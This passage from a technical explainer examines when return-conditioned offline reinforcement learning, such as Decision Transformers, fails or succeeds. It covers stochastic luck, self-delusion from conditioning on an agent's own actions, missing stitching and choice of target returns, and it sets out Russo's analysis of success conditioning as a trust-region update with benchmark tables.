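The gambling example shows what a perfect model would do. *You Can't Count on Luck* tests how much luck harms trained networks by comparing the Decision Transformer with CQL, the value-based method, on logs from three tasks. Each score below is a method's highest average return over three training runs. For the Decision Transformer, this is the best result across the targets tried. The maximum on every task is 1.

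| Task | Logged steps | Source of the log | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 100,000 | Random choices | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 1 million | A partly random player, and a player that always uses the rightmost column | 0.80 (disputed below) | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 5 million | A random player and a trained expert | 0.57 | 0.70 |

On the gambling task, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 between runs, so the result is compatible with the predicted −0.17. CQL found the safe option in every run.

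In Connect Four, two players drop pieces into columns, and the first to line up four wins. The opponent here usually plays well, but it has a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. One of the two players in the log drops every piece into that column, which presumably wins only when the opponent fails to block it. These lucky wins are labelled with the same return, 1, as skilful ones, so the return-conditioned agent sometimes plays as if the opponent will fail to block.

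For example, suppose one player always uses the rightmost column and wins one game in five, the other player always wins, and each played half the games in the log. One sixth of the logged wins then come from the rightmost-column strategy. A model conditioned on winning would use that strategy in a sixth of its games and lose four out of five of those. It would use the strategy more often if lucky wins made up a larger share of the wins in the log.

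The paper gives two conflicting figures for the Decision Transformer's score in Connect Four. Its table lists 0.8, but according to its text, the return-conditioned agent can't get an average return above 0.2, which the paper equates with winning 60% of games. A difference in scale doesn't explain the conflict. If 0.8 is the share of games won, the agent loses at most 20% of its games, so its average return is at least 0.6. If 0.8 is an average return, as the table's caption indicates, the agent wins at least 80% of its games, not 60%. Both figures are below ESPER's 0.99 from the same log, so the agent falls short of what the data allow. Whether it beats CQL is uncertain, since CQL's 0.61 lies between the two figures.

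In the puzzle 2048, which has no opponent, the player slides numbered tiles together to form larger ones, and new tiles appear at random. In this simplified version, the agent gets 1 point if it makes a tile worth 128 and nothing otherwise. Some of the random player's games succeed because of lucky tiles, and a model conditioned on success imitates those games along with the expert's. The Decision Transformer won 57% of its games, CQL 70% and ESPER 81%. The gap between the Decision Transformer and CQL is modest given three runs and standard deviations of 5 and 9 percentage points. The comparison with ESPER is better evidence that the conditioning causes the problem, because ESPER used the same network and training code as the Decision Transformer and changed only what the network was conditioned on.

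On this task, training on all 5 million steps of the log instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned agent, while ESPER came closer to its targets. The same pattern appeared when a simple feedforward network replaced the transformer. These experiments are small by 2026 standards, and they don't show what a very large network would do. But the calculation for the gambling task holds even for a perfect network, so scale alone can't remove the problem there.

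This problem can also arise outside tasks built to expose it. Driving and conversation involve other people whose reactions are partly unpredictable, and even a fully deterministic environment can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. But chance in the environment doesn't guarantee a bad result. Rawat tested several offline methods on a simulated shop with 30 units of perishable stock, 20 periods in which to sell them and random demand. The log had 500 episodes from a pricing rule that was already close to optimal. A small return-conditioned network earned 97.0% of the best possible return and the Decision Transformer 96.3%, ahead of CQL at 92.6%.

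Most of that success comes from the data. Plain behaviour cloning earned 96.8%, so the target return made almost no difference. When nearly all the logged actions are good, a model that favours lucky attempts still copies good actions. Rawat then made the log noisier by drawing 90% of the prices at random. Both return-conditioned models dropped to 86%, while behaviour cloning stayed between 95% and 97% and CQL stayed near 92%. Rawat attributes the drop to a lack of data close to the target return. Luck could also explain it, since a high return in the noisy log is weaker evidence of good pricing. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

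### When a model learns from its own actions

Sequence models can also fail in uncertain environments even without a high target. When a hidden cause affects both what the demonstrator did and what happened next, the model treats its own past actions as evidence about that cause. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls these failures *delusions*.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The prize is in each box half the time, so half the log shows the expert finding a prize in box 1, the other half shows the same with box 2, and no entry shows a frog. A model trains on this log, which records the boxes opened and their contents but not what the expert knew.

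This model predicts the expert well. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box opened. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

The prize must be in box 1, because the expert would not have opened it otherwise.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it reasonably picks each box with probability one half. But once it has picked, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in the chosen box, whichever box that is. The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice does not, so the true probability that the chosen box holds the prize is still one half.

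The remedy is to distinguish between *conditioning* on an action and *intervening* on it. To condition on an action is to learn that it occurred and to update beliefs about everything that might have led to it. To intervene is to set the action from outside, which cuts its link with its usual causes. The standard notation for an intervention is $do(a)$. In the example,

$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = P(\theta=1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

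An agent can still learn from the consequences of an intervention. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it knows the prize is in box 2. But it can't learn where the prize is from its choice of box 1 alone.

With a single choice, the delusion makes the prediction wrong but doesn't harm the agent, because it has already opened the box. The harm comes when later actions depend on the false belief. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model imitates this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best.

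If the model conditions on its own actions, it treats each pull as if the expert had made it. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm, compared with any other, by 6. A payout multiplies the odds by a further 3, and a failure divides them by 3. Even a pull that pays nothing therefore doubles the odds, so the model becomes more confident that an arm is the best each time it pulls it, whatever the result.

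In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the model settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, it pulled the same arm in 19 of the 20 rounds and got only five payouts. When the model treated its past pulls as interventions, only the payouts changed its beliefs. In each of three runs, it tried several arms and pulled the best one in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. A language model can make the same mistake if it writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

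The gambling example has no hidden cause of this kind. The behaviour policy chose its gambles at random, so the small gamble wins half the time whether one conditions on the action or intervenes on it. The error comes from selecting attempts by their outcome, which discards the losing gambles. In the box example, the model trains on the whole log without a target return, and it goes wrong because the expert knew something that the log doesn't record.

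Ortega and colleagues also use the word "delusion" for some failures of return-conditioning. Suppose the warehouse is well stocked on some days and nearly empty on others, and the cart can't detect which kind of day it is. Large returns occur only on well-stocked days. If someone enters a high target, the model acts as if the warehouse were well stocked today, although the choice of target has no effect on the stock. Here, as in the gambling example, the model treats the target as evidence about something the agent doesn't control. Treating past actions as interventions would not fix either case, because the false evidence comes from the target.

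The two problems can occur together. If the driver in the log knew how well stocked the warehouse was and chose lanes accordingly, a model without that knowledge could be misled by both its target return and its own past turns. Delusions are probably a small problem on the benchmarks where return-conditioned models did well, because a simulated robot's full state leaves few hidden causes to infer. Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect is small whenever observations reveal enough about the task and the expert's intentions.

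When hidden causes do matter, delusions are hard to correct with offline data. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model chooses an action and the expert then shows what they would have done at that point. The model is penalized for giving the expert's action a low probability, but it continues from its own action, so it learns how an informed expert would proceed after a choice the expert didn't make. This requires an expert who can answer during training, which a log can't replace. If the expert opened box 1 and the model chooses box 2, the record doesn't show what would have followed. A record in which the expert did open box 2 doesn't supply the answer, because the prize was in a different place in that case. A larger log doesn't solve this, and learning to act from such logs without assumptions about the hidden causes was an open problem when Ortega and colleagues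 wrote in 2021.

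## Can a conditioned model do better than the best attempts in its data?

In deterministic environments, the guarantee for return-conditioned models covers only returns that some recorded attempt earned from the same starting state, so a model can reliably beat the average attempt but not the best one. The best attempts can also be extremely rare in the data, even when each of their moves is fairly common.

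### When good returns are too rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with an example that we can set in the warehouse. At a fork, the driver tosses a coin to choose between two aisles. In the left aisle, one of the two moves collects 1 point, and the cart can repeat it until the attempt ends. In the right aisle, the collecting move earns half a point. The other move in either aisle sends the cart somewhere with no more rewards. The driver makes the collecting move 10% of the time on the left and 50% of the time on the right.

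The left aisle is better, since a cart that always makes the collecting move earns twice as much there. But earning $k$ points on the left takes $k$ collecting moves in a row, which has a probability of $0.1^k$. On the right it takes $2k$ such moves, with a probability of $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. Most attempts that earned 1, 2 or 3 points therefore used the right aisle, and a model given one of these targets is more likely to choose it too. A target of 0 makes the left aisle more likely, but the cart then collects nothing. The model goes left and keeps collecting only if the target is too high to reach on the right, which means more than about half the number of steps.

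In an attempt of $H$ steps, the driver earns such a return with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, so it takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ attempts for the log to contain one, or ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming only requires each move to appear in the log once. The rarest move, collecting on the left, occurs in one attempt out of 20, so a hundred attempts would almost certainly be enough.

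Brandfonbrener and colleagues go too far when they add that every target that beats the driver is this hard to learn. A return of 1 occurs in about a tenth of the attempts, and by their own theorem a model with that target earns 1 point, while the driver averages about 0.3. Learning to use the better aisle does take exponentially many attempts. With 20 steps and a log of a million attempts, the best recorded return would typically be about 9 points, all from the right aisle, while the left aisle offers 19.

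Rare returns are also hard for a network to learn when they do occur. Training minimizes the network's average error over all the returns in the log, but when the model acts, only its error at the target matters. If the target accounts for 1% of the data, the network can be badly wrong there and still have a low average error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss in return proportional to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the return coverage. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, though they don't know whether this rate is the best possible. In practice, low-return attempts can make up for some of the missing data. Chen and colleagues suggested this when cloning only the best attempts did badly on Atari.

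### When no attempt contains the whole route

A log can also contain every part of the best route without containing the whole route. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, adapted here to the warehouse, some carts start at dock A. Half of them enter a corridor and always take its empty lane, the other half turn elsewhere, and none of them earn anything. Other carts start at dock B, enter the same corridor and always take the lane with a parcel worth 1 point. A new cart starting at dock A should enter the corridor and then take the lane with the parcel.

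Dynamic programming finds this route easily. The corridor is worth 1 point because the carts from dock B earned 1 point from there, so turning into it from dock A is also worth 1 point.

The conditioned model never collects the parcel. Every attempt from dock A returned 0, so the model has no examples of a target of 1 there. With a target of 0, it turns into the corridor half the time. Its target in the corridor is still 0, so it takes the empty lane. If someone raised the target to 1 once the cart was in the corridor, a model that uses only the current state would collect the parcel in half of its attempts. A Decision Transformer would still fail, because its input includes the earlier steps and no recorded cart from dock A took the lane with the parcel.

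The return-to-go labels cause the problem because each one records how a single attempt ended. Turning into the corridor from dock A is labelled 0 because those drivers chose badly afterwards. Dynamic programming instead uses the best known value of the corridor, whichever attempt it came from. More attempts by the same two groups of carts would not change the labels.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that a return-conditioned model can fall short of the best possible return even if the log contains every action in every state of a deterministic environment. For models that use only the current state, they construct two environments with different rewards but identical training data, because the return-to-go labels don't reveal the individual rewards. Any such model falls short by at least half a point in one of the two. Their result for Decision Transformers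 holds for any length of history but also assumes that a model given an unfamiliar target return mixes the actions of the recorded attempts.

A real network might generalize better than this assumption allows. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by simulating a point that moves around a plane with a wall and gets a reward only at a goal. In one dataset, some attempts went up from the starting area and missed the goal, while others started on the left and reached it. The two-layer network from Emmons and colleagues did almost as well as dynamic programming, but the Decision Transformer failed completely. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added attempts that went right from the starting area, making that the most common choice, the two-layer network failed too.

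The network's earlier success therefore had little to do with the target. At the start, where the target was unfamiliar, it did what most attempts did, which happened to take it to a place from which other attempts had reached the goal.

### Where conditioning loses to dynamic programming, and where it wins

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested return coverage directly, by changing the rewards while keeping the recorded movements the same. The data contained 100 random walks of 400 steps each, which drifted towards the top right of a plane, and the goal was a region in the centre.

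With the first reward, the point gained 1 for each step inside the goal and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it. The ring was larger than the goal, so even a walk that reached the goal usually lost more than it gained, and the log contained few positive returns, if any. None of the return-conditioned models learned to earn a positive return. The second reward had no penalty, and every positive return came from a walk that had visited the goal, but the models still did poorly.

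The third reward fell off gradually with distance from the goal, so returns differed even among walks that missed it. The models did well with this reward, though not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), a dynamic programming method that estimates values only from recorded actions. IQL could learn from the same walks under all three rewards because it doesn't need any single walk to be good throughout.

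Dynamic programming also performed better on most of the D4RL logs that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. The gap was widest in AntMaze, where the recorded behaviour is very random and a good policy depends on stitching. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) lists scores of 65.6 for the Decision Transformer and 87.5 for IQL in the smallest maze. In one of the medium mazes, the Decision Transformer scores 4.3, the two-layer network 4.5 and IQL 71.2. The gap is much smaller on a log from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with dense rewards, where the Decision Transformer scores 36.6 and IQL 44.1.

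Conditioning did best on a log of people controlling a robot hand that turns a pen. This log has only 25 attempts, but they are good. It covers few states, which made one of the two dynamic programming methods very unstable. IQL was more stable and performed about as well as the two-layer network, but the Decision Transformer beat it. Dynamic programming performed better on a log with 5,000 expert attempts at the same task. So conditioning seems to have the advantage when a log is small and its attempts are already good.

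Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason why conditioning can also outperform Q-learning when data is plentiful. A Q network has to be able to represent the result of every Bellman backup during training, a requirement called Bellman completeness, while a conditioned model only has to represent the final policy. They construct deterministic tasks in which the best policy is simple but the rewards follow a complicated pattern. A policy network of constant width is enough for these tasks, but a two-layer Q network has to grow in proportion to the number of states. Making a Q network bigger also doesn't guarantee Bellman completeness. However, the conditioned model still needs examples of the best attempts.

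### Asking for more than the data contain

People often try to exceed the best attempts in the data by entering a higher target. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that users generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return, and that the Decision Transformer performs worse when the target is too high or too low.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on the two-layer network. They set the target 70%, 90% or 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. "Medium" logs come from a mediocre policy, and half of each "medium-expert" log comes from an expert.

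| Log | Target at 70% | Target at 90% | Target at 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |
| Average of all nine logs | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.9 |

A high target produces expert behaviour if the log contains expert attempts, but if it doesn't, raising the target lowers the score. On the medium HalfCheetah log, raising the target from 70% to 110% cuts the network's score by two fifths. No fixed target works well on all the logs, so a user has to know what a log contains or try several targets in the real environment, and offline learning is supposed to avoid such trials.

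Some models hardly respond to the target. Yang and Zhang tested several models with target returns across the whole range of the benchmark, making 30 attempts per target, and measured the root mean squared error between the requested and achieved scores. On the medium HalfCheetah log, the Decision Transformer's error was 29.2 points. A policy that always scored 42.6, the Decision Transformer's usual result on this log, would have an error of about 30 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the target had almost no effect. On the medium log from Hopper, a one-legged robot, the error was only 16.1, about half that of a policy that ignored the target.

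The range of returns in the data probably explains much of this. The medium HalfCheetah log comes from one mediocre policy, so its episodes presumably have similar returns and the network can predict actions well without using the return.

Adding a learned Q function can raise the score but also make the model follow its target less closely. The table gives averages over nine locomotion logs.

| Model | Score | Gap between target and result |
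|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT (trained to prefer actions with a high Q) | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT's training favours the actions with the highest Q whatever the target is, so it tends to do well even when given a low target. Yang and Zhang's Q-ALIGN DT uses the Q function to tie the quality of its actions to the target. During training, it shifts the target slightly up or down and compares the network's predicted actions before and after. It penalises the network if a higher target leads to an action with a lower Q, or a lower target to one with a higher Q. The Q function also trains on actions the network predicts for raised targets, so it learns the value of behaviour better than the log's average.

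The resulting network can run at different speeds when only the target changes. It averaged −142 on a task that rewards matching a given speed, which it was not trained to do, while the Decision Transformer averaged −765 (higher is better). Q-ALIGN DT also scored 85.6 in the medium maze where the Decision Transformer scored 4.3. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized assumptions, Q-ALIGN DT chooses the action with the highest Q as the target grows without limit. Its high scores at high targets are therefore better evidence for the value function than for conditioning.

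How the return enters the network also matters. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that the Decision Transformer receives a series of returns-to-go, although only the latest describes the future. The earlier ones differ from it only by rewards the agent has already collected. Their Decoupled Decision Transformer leaves returns out of the sequence and uses the latest one to rescale and shift the network's internal signals just before it predicts an action.

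This raised the average score over nine locomotion logs from 75.0 to 82.6. Much of the gain came from the medium Hopper log, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4, while the score on the medium HalfCheetah log rose by only half a point. The new way of feeding in the latest return, possibly together with the shorter sequence, must account for most of the Hopper gain, because hiding the old returns and leaving the rest of the design alone raised that score only to 69.1. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to removing redundant inputs.

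On the puzzle 2048, the original and decoupled versions both scored 0.93, while *You Can't Count on Luck* reports 0.57 for a Decision Transformer trained on the same log. The earlier paper's weak result therefore doesn't hold for every implementation. Wang and colleagues always take the most probable action, which may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing a high but plausible target

A model can avoid impossible targets by estimating which returns are likely. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network on recorded play from 41 Atari games. The log came from learning agents at every stage of their training, so it mixed good and bad play, and a suitable target differed from game to game. Their network predicts the return as well as the action. At each step, it draws a target $R$ with a probability proportional to

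$$P(R \mid \text{history}) \times \exp\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

The first factor is the network's prediction of how likely the return is. The second favours high returns, and $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. Lee and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10, so the second factor weights the highest return about 22,000 times as heavily as the lowest.

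In the original warehouse, the coin-tossing driver earns 0, 1, 2 and 3 points equally often, and this rule picks a target of 3 about 96% of the time. If only one attempt in 10,000 had earned 3 points and the other returns were equally common, it would pick 3 less than 1% of the time and 2 about 96% of the time. The rule thus rarely picks returns to which the network assigns a very low probability, including very good returns that are possible but rare, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two aisles.

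The return-conditioned network reached 126% of human performance across the 41 games, while the recorded play averaged 101%. In 31 of the games, it beat a version that cloned the recorded play without using returns. It also did better when trained on all the data than on the best 10%, so the poor attempts were useful. Its performance improved with network size, whereas that of CQL trained on the same games did not. Agents trained on a single game were still the strongest.

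In several games, the model's three best attempts averaged a higher score than the best attempt in the data. A conditioned model can therefore sometimes surpass its best examples, although this comparison uses the model's best attempts instead of its typical ones, and Lee and colleagues trained the model only once. This may be because the model draws a new target at every step. Its target can rise if it reaches a situation from which other recorded attempts did very well, whereas the usual procedure only subtracts the rewards received so far from the initial target.

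### Adding the ability to stitch

Zhou and colleagues keep the conditioned model but train it on better attempts. Their method, MBRCSL, trains one network to predict the result of each action and another to imitate the behaviour policy. It then generates new attempts by running the second network in the environment predicted by the first. A simulated cart from dock A can turn into the corridor and sometimes take the lane with the parcel. This happens because the imitating network uses only the current state, and the carts from dock B took that lane. MBRCSL keeps the simulated attempts whose predicted return is higher than any in the log and trains a return-conditioned model on them.

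In one maze test, half of the recorded attempts reached the goal by a detour, and the other half followed the start of the shortest route but stopped partway. The best recorded attempt had a return of 71.8, while MBRCSL averaged 91.5, the Decision Transformer 57.2 and CQL 34.8. In three robot-arm tasks, some recorded attempts showed only the first phase, such as opening a drawer, and others only the second, such as grasping the object inside. MBRCSL succeeded in 48% to 68% of its attempts, CQL in 11% to 34%, and the Decision Transformer in none.

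Part of this success comes from imitation alone. In the blocked-drawer task, the imitating network already succeeded 61% of the time, and MBRCSL succeeded 68% of the time. The improvement was much larger in the task of placing an object in a tray, from 7% to 48%. When good attempts are rare, the method also has to generate many to find one. In the example with the two aisles, the imitating network would still need about $10^{H/2}$ imagined attempts to produce one good one, which is impractical even though imagined attempts are easier to generate than real ones. Zhou and colleagues leave stochastic environments, where the best imagined attempts may just be lucky, as an open problem.

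Liu and colleagues instead replace the target at each step with the highest return-to-go that any recorded attempt achieved from the current state. Suppose that the warehouse log has only two attempts, left-left and right-right, and that the parcel at the first fork is worth 3 points instead of 1. An ordinary model given the best recorded return, 3, as its target sends the cart left to collect the 3 points. Its target is then 0, so it sends the cart left again at the second fork. With the new rule, the target at the second fork is 2, because the other attempt earned 2 points from there. The cart goes right and finishes with 5 points, more than either attempt in the log. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the new rule never does worse than the usual one.

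It doesn't always find the best route. If the first parcel is worth 1 point again, left-left returned 1 and right-right returned 2. The highest return-to-go at the first fork is then 2, so the cart goes right and misses the route worth 3. To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose going back through the log and correcting the labels. For each recorded move, they add its reward to the highest return-to-go known from the next state, and replace the old label if the sum is higher. Going left at the first fork now has the label 1 + 2 = 3, so the cart takes the best route. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with attempts of $H$ steps, $H - 1$ passes through the log are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

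Each pass of the method adds a reward to the maximum over what can follow, which is a Bellman backup restricted to the logged data. Liu and colleagues distinguish the method from dynamic programming because each pass relies only on labels from the previous one, but the same is true of value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming. The method overcomes the limits of conditioning by restoring the Bellman backup, which return-conditioned models were designed to leave out.

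Using the highest recorded return as the target also makes the method more sensitive to luck. In the gambling example, the target would be 5 points, and the model would always take the large gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can be arbitrarily bad in stochastic environments.

Liu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate a very high return-to-go for each state, since exact states rarely recur in a large environment. With targets from this network, the two-layer model averaged 66.9 on the nine locomotion logs, compared with 58.2 for the best of the three fixed targets. In the medium AntMaze mazes, with better targets alone, the two-layer model scored below 1 and a Decision Transformer below 4. Adding a learned Q function to the training raised the score in one of these mazes to about 50.

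## When does conditioning on success improve behaviour?

In stochastic environments, conditioning on a particular return can lower an agent's average return. Conditioning on success by a yes-or-no criterion is safer. Russo proves that, even in these environments, a policy that acts exactly as the behaviour policy did in its successful attempts will succeed at least as often as the behaviour policy. The improvement may be small, however, and the guarantee covers only the success rate, so a badly chosen criterion can still reduce the average return.

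### Why the success rate cannot fall

With a yes-or-no criterion, $V(s)$ is the behaviour policy's chance of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its chance after taking action $a$ there. The Bayes formula from earlier then gives the new policy:

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

An action that succeeds twice as often as the average becomes twice as likely.

Now suppose the agent takes one action from the new policy and then goes back to the old one. Its chance of success is the average of $Q$ under the new policy:

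$$\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)^2}{V(s)} \ge V(s)$$

The inequality holds because $V$ is the behaviour policy's average $Q$, and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the same argument in 2022. If the agent also takes its next action from the new policy, its chance of success again can't fall. Repeating this step until the end of the attempt replaces the old policy completely.

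The argument still holds when success depends partly on luck, because $Q$ also counts the attempts in which the action failed. In the original warehouse, suppose the 2-point parcel is missing one day in five, and an attempt succeeds if the cart collects both parcels. The coin-tossing driver succeeds 20% of the time. In every successful attempt the driver went left and then right, so the new policy always takes that route. It succeeds 80% of the time, and no policy can do better.

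The argument requires the state to include whatever the behaviour policy based its choices on. Russo points out that if several policies produced the log, the state may have to contain the whole history. The problem is harder when the expert knew something the model doesn't. In the earlier example of the prize and the frog, the expert always knew where the prize was, so every attempt in the log succeeded. A model without that knowledge succeeds half the time, and conditioning on success can't help because the log has no failures to remove.

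### How large the improvement is

The average of $Q^2$ equals $V^2$ plus the variance of $Q$. One action from the new policy therefore raises the chance of success from $V$ to $V + \mathrm{Var}(Q)/V$. As a fraction of $V$, the gain is

$$I(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \beta}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

Russo calls this quantity *action-influence*. It measures how much the chance of success varies with the behaviour policy's own random choices. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action, or if all the actions it takes succeed equally often.

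Action-influence also measures how far the policy moves. One standard measure of the distance between two policies is the chi-squared divergence, written $\chi^2$. For each action, it takes the new probability divided by the old one, subtracts 1 and squares the result. It then averages these squares over the old policy's actions. Here the ratio of new to old probability is $Q/V$, so subtracting 1 leaves $A/V$, the advantage divided by $V$. The average square of $A/V$ is $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/V^2$ again. So three quantities are equal in every state:

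$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_+}[A(s,a)]}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \beta) = I(s)$$

The left side is the relative gain from a single action. Over a whole attempt, the success rate rises by the sum of $V(s)\,I(s)$ over the states that the new policy visits, with each state weighted by its average number of visits. In the warehouse with the unreliable parcel, the influence $I$ is 1 at both forks. $V$ is 0.2 at the first fork and 0.4 at the second once the cart has the first parcel. The success rate therefore rises by 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, from 20% to 80%.

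Most tasks don't work out so neatly. The table compares three problems with a single choice.

| Problem | Success rate before | Action-influence | Success rate after | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly equal arms | 0.50000 | 0.0001 | 0.50005 | 0.505 |
| A perfect action that is very rare | 0.50005 | 0.0001 | 0.50010 | 1 |
| A good action that is fairly rare | 0.18 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

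The first row is Russo's slot machine from earlier, with arms that pay off 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Each arm's success rate differs from the average by 1% of that average, so the relative gain is 1% squared, or 0.0001. A larger log would not increase the gain. A learner that estimated the two success rates would need roughly 20,000 pulls of each arm to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, but it could then pull the better arm every time.

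The last row is the problem from Brandfonbrener and colleagues in which no target return gives the best policy, here with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and the behaviour policy takes the good one in only 10% of attempts. The conditioned policy again takes each action half the time, so its success rate is 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the behaviour policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues present the problem as a failure because the conditioned policy falls 0.4 short of the best, but it still nearly triples the behaviour policy's success rate.

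Russo suggests using the identity as a test before deploying the new policy. A developer can't see the improvement until the agent acts, but can measure during training how much the policy has changed, by running the old and new networks on successful attempts held out from the log. If the policy has hardly changed, the gain will be small.

However, the change can also be small when the old policy is far from optimal. In the middle row of the table, one action always succeeds, but the behaviour policy takes it only once in 10,000 attempts, and every other action succeeds half the time. The influence and the gain are both about the same as for the two nearly equal arms, although always taking the perfect action would double the success rate. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training. Training error can also move a network away from the old policy, and this change brings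 no improvement.

### A cautious kind of optimization

Russo shows that conditioning on success, which looks like plain imitation, exactly solves a *trust-region* optimization problem. Trust-region methods maximize an estimate of the improvement, but only among policies close to the current one, because the estimate becomes unreliable further away. Here, the estimate is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. It is imperfect because the new policy may visit those states more or less often.

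The success-conditioned policy has the highest estimate among all policies whose chi-squared divergence from the original policy is no more than the action-influence. The divergence and the action-influence are both summed over the states in successful attempts. For a given divergence, the estimate rises most if each action's probability changes, relative to its old value, in proportion to $A/V$. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities in exactly this way, and the resulting divergence equals the limit.

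Russo's plain-language summary for the 2026 ICML conference describes imitating success as a familiar kind of reinforcement learning update. In Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard method of this kind, a developer chooses how far the policy may move. In success conditioning, the data determine that limit, which keeps the step safe but can make it smaller than necessary. In the example with two nearly equal arms, the limit is 0.0001, although moving all the way to the better arm would do no harm.

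Rare actions gain so little because the chi-squared divergence, which measures the distance between the policies, divides by the old probability. Raising the probability of a rare action therefore uses up much more of the limit than dropping a common action. TRPO has the opposite tendency, since its distance becomes infinite if the new policy drops an action altogether.

Other methods use the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, which also discourages rare actions but less strongly. If an action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 under either measure, the chi-squared limit would let the action's probability rise to about 1%, and the KL limit to about 16%. Russo proves that this gap widens as the action gets rarer.

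Brun and Sun argue that this caution can be an advantage because success conditioning avoids drastic changes in the distribution of actions, which can make learning unstable. The new policy also still tries every action that has ever led to success, so it can keep collecting data about all of them. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value stops learning about the others.

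### What a trained network keeps of the guarantee

The theorem is about exact conditioning, and a trained network only approximates it. If $\rho$ is a policy's success rate and $\hat\pi$ is the policy the network has learned, Russo gives the bound

$$|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)| \le \sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{2}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the network's excess loss, meaning how far its prediction loss per successful attempt exceeds the lowest possible. $M$ compares how often the exact new policy visits a state with how often successful attempts in the log did, and takes the largest such ratio over all states. (The definition in Russo's main text has this ratio upside down, but the proof uses it this way round.)

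In a deterministic environment, such as text generation, $M$ is 1. An excess loss of 0.02 then allows the success rate to be off by up to 10 percentage points. In the slot-machine example, the excess loss would have to stay below about 5 billionths to guarantee that training error doesn't cancel the gain of 0.00005. The guarantee therefore has little practical value where action-influence is tiny.

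Randomness in the environment can make $M$ much larger. States that follow bad luck are rare among successful attempts, because most attempts that reached them failed. The new policy will still encounter bad luck at the usual rate, but the network will have trained on few examples of how to recover from it.

### When success stands in for something else

The guarantee does not contradict the failures caused by chance, because it applies only to the criterion one conditions on. In the gambling example from *You Can't Count on Luck*, a target of 5 points raised the chance of winning 5 points from one in six to one in two, while the average return fell from −2.17 to −5. The theorem applies to exact and minimum returns because both are yes-or-no criteria. But someone who conditions on either one to get a high average return is using it as a *proxy* for the real objective.

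Russo's alternative, the random labels from the earlier comparison of targets, keeps the real objective. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure 6 points and a gamble that pays 10 points 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 4 points, so a behaviour policy that chooses each option half the time averages 5.

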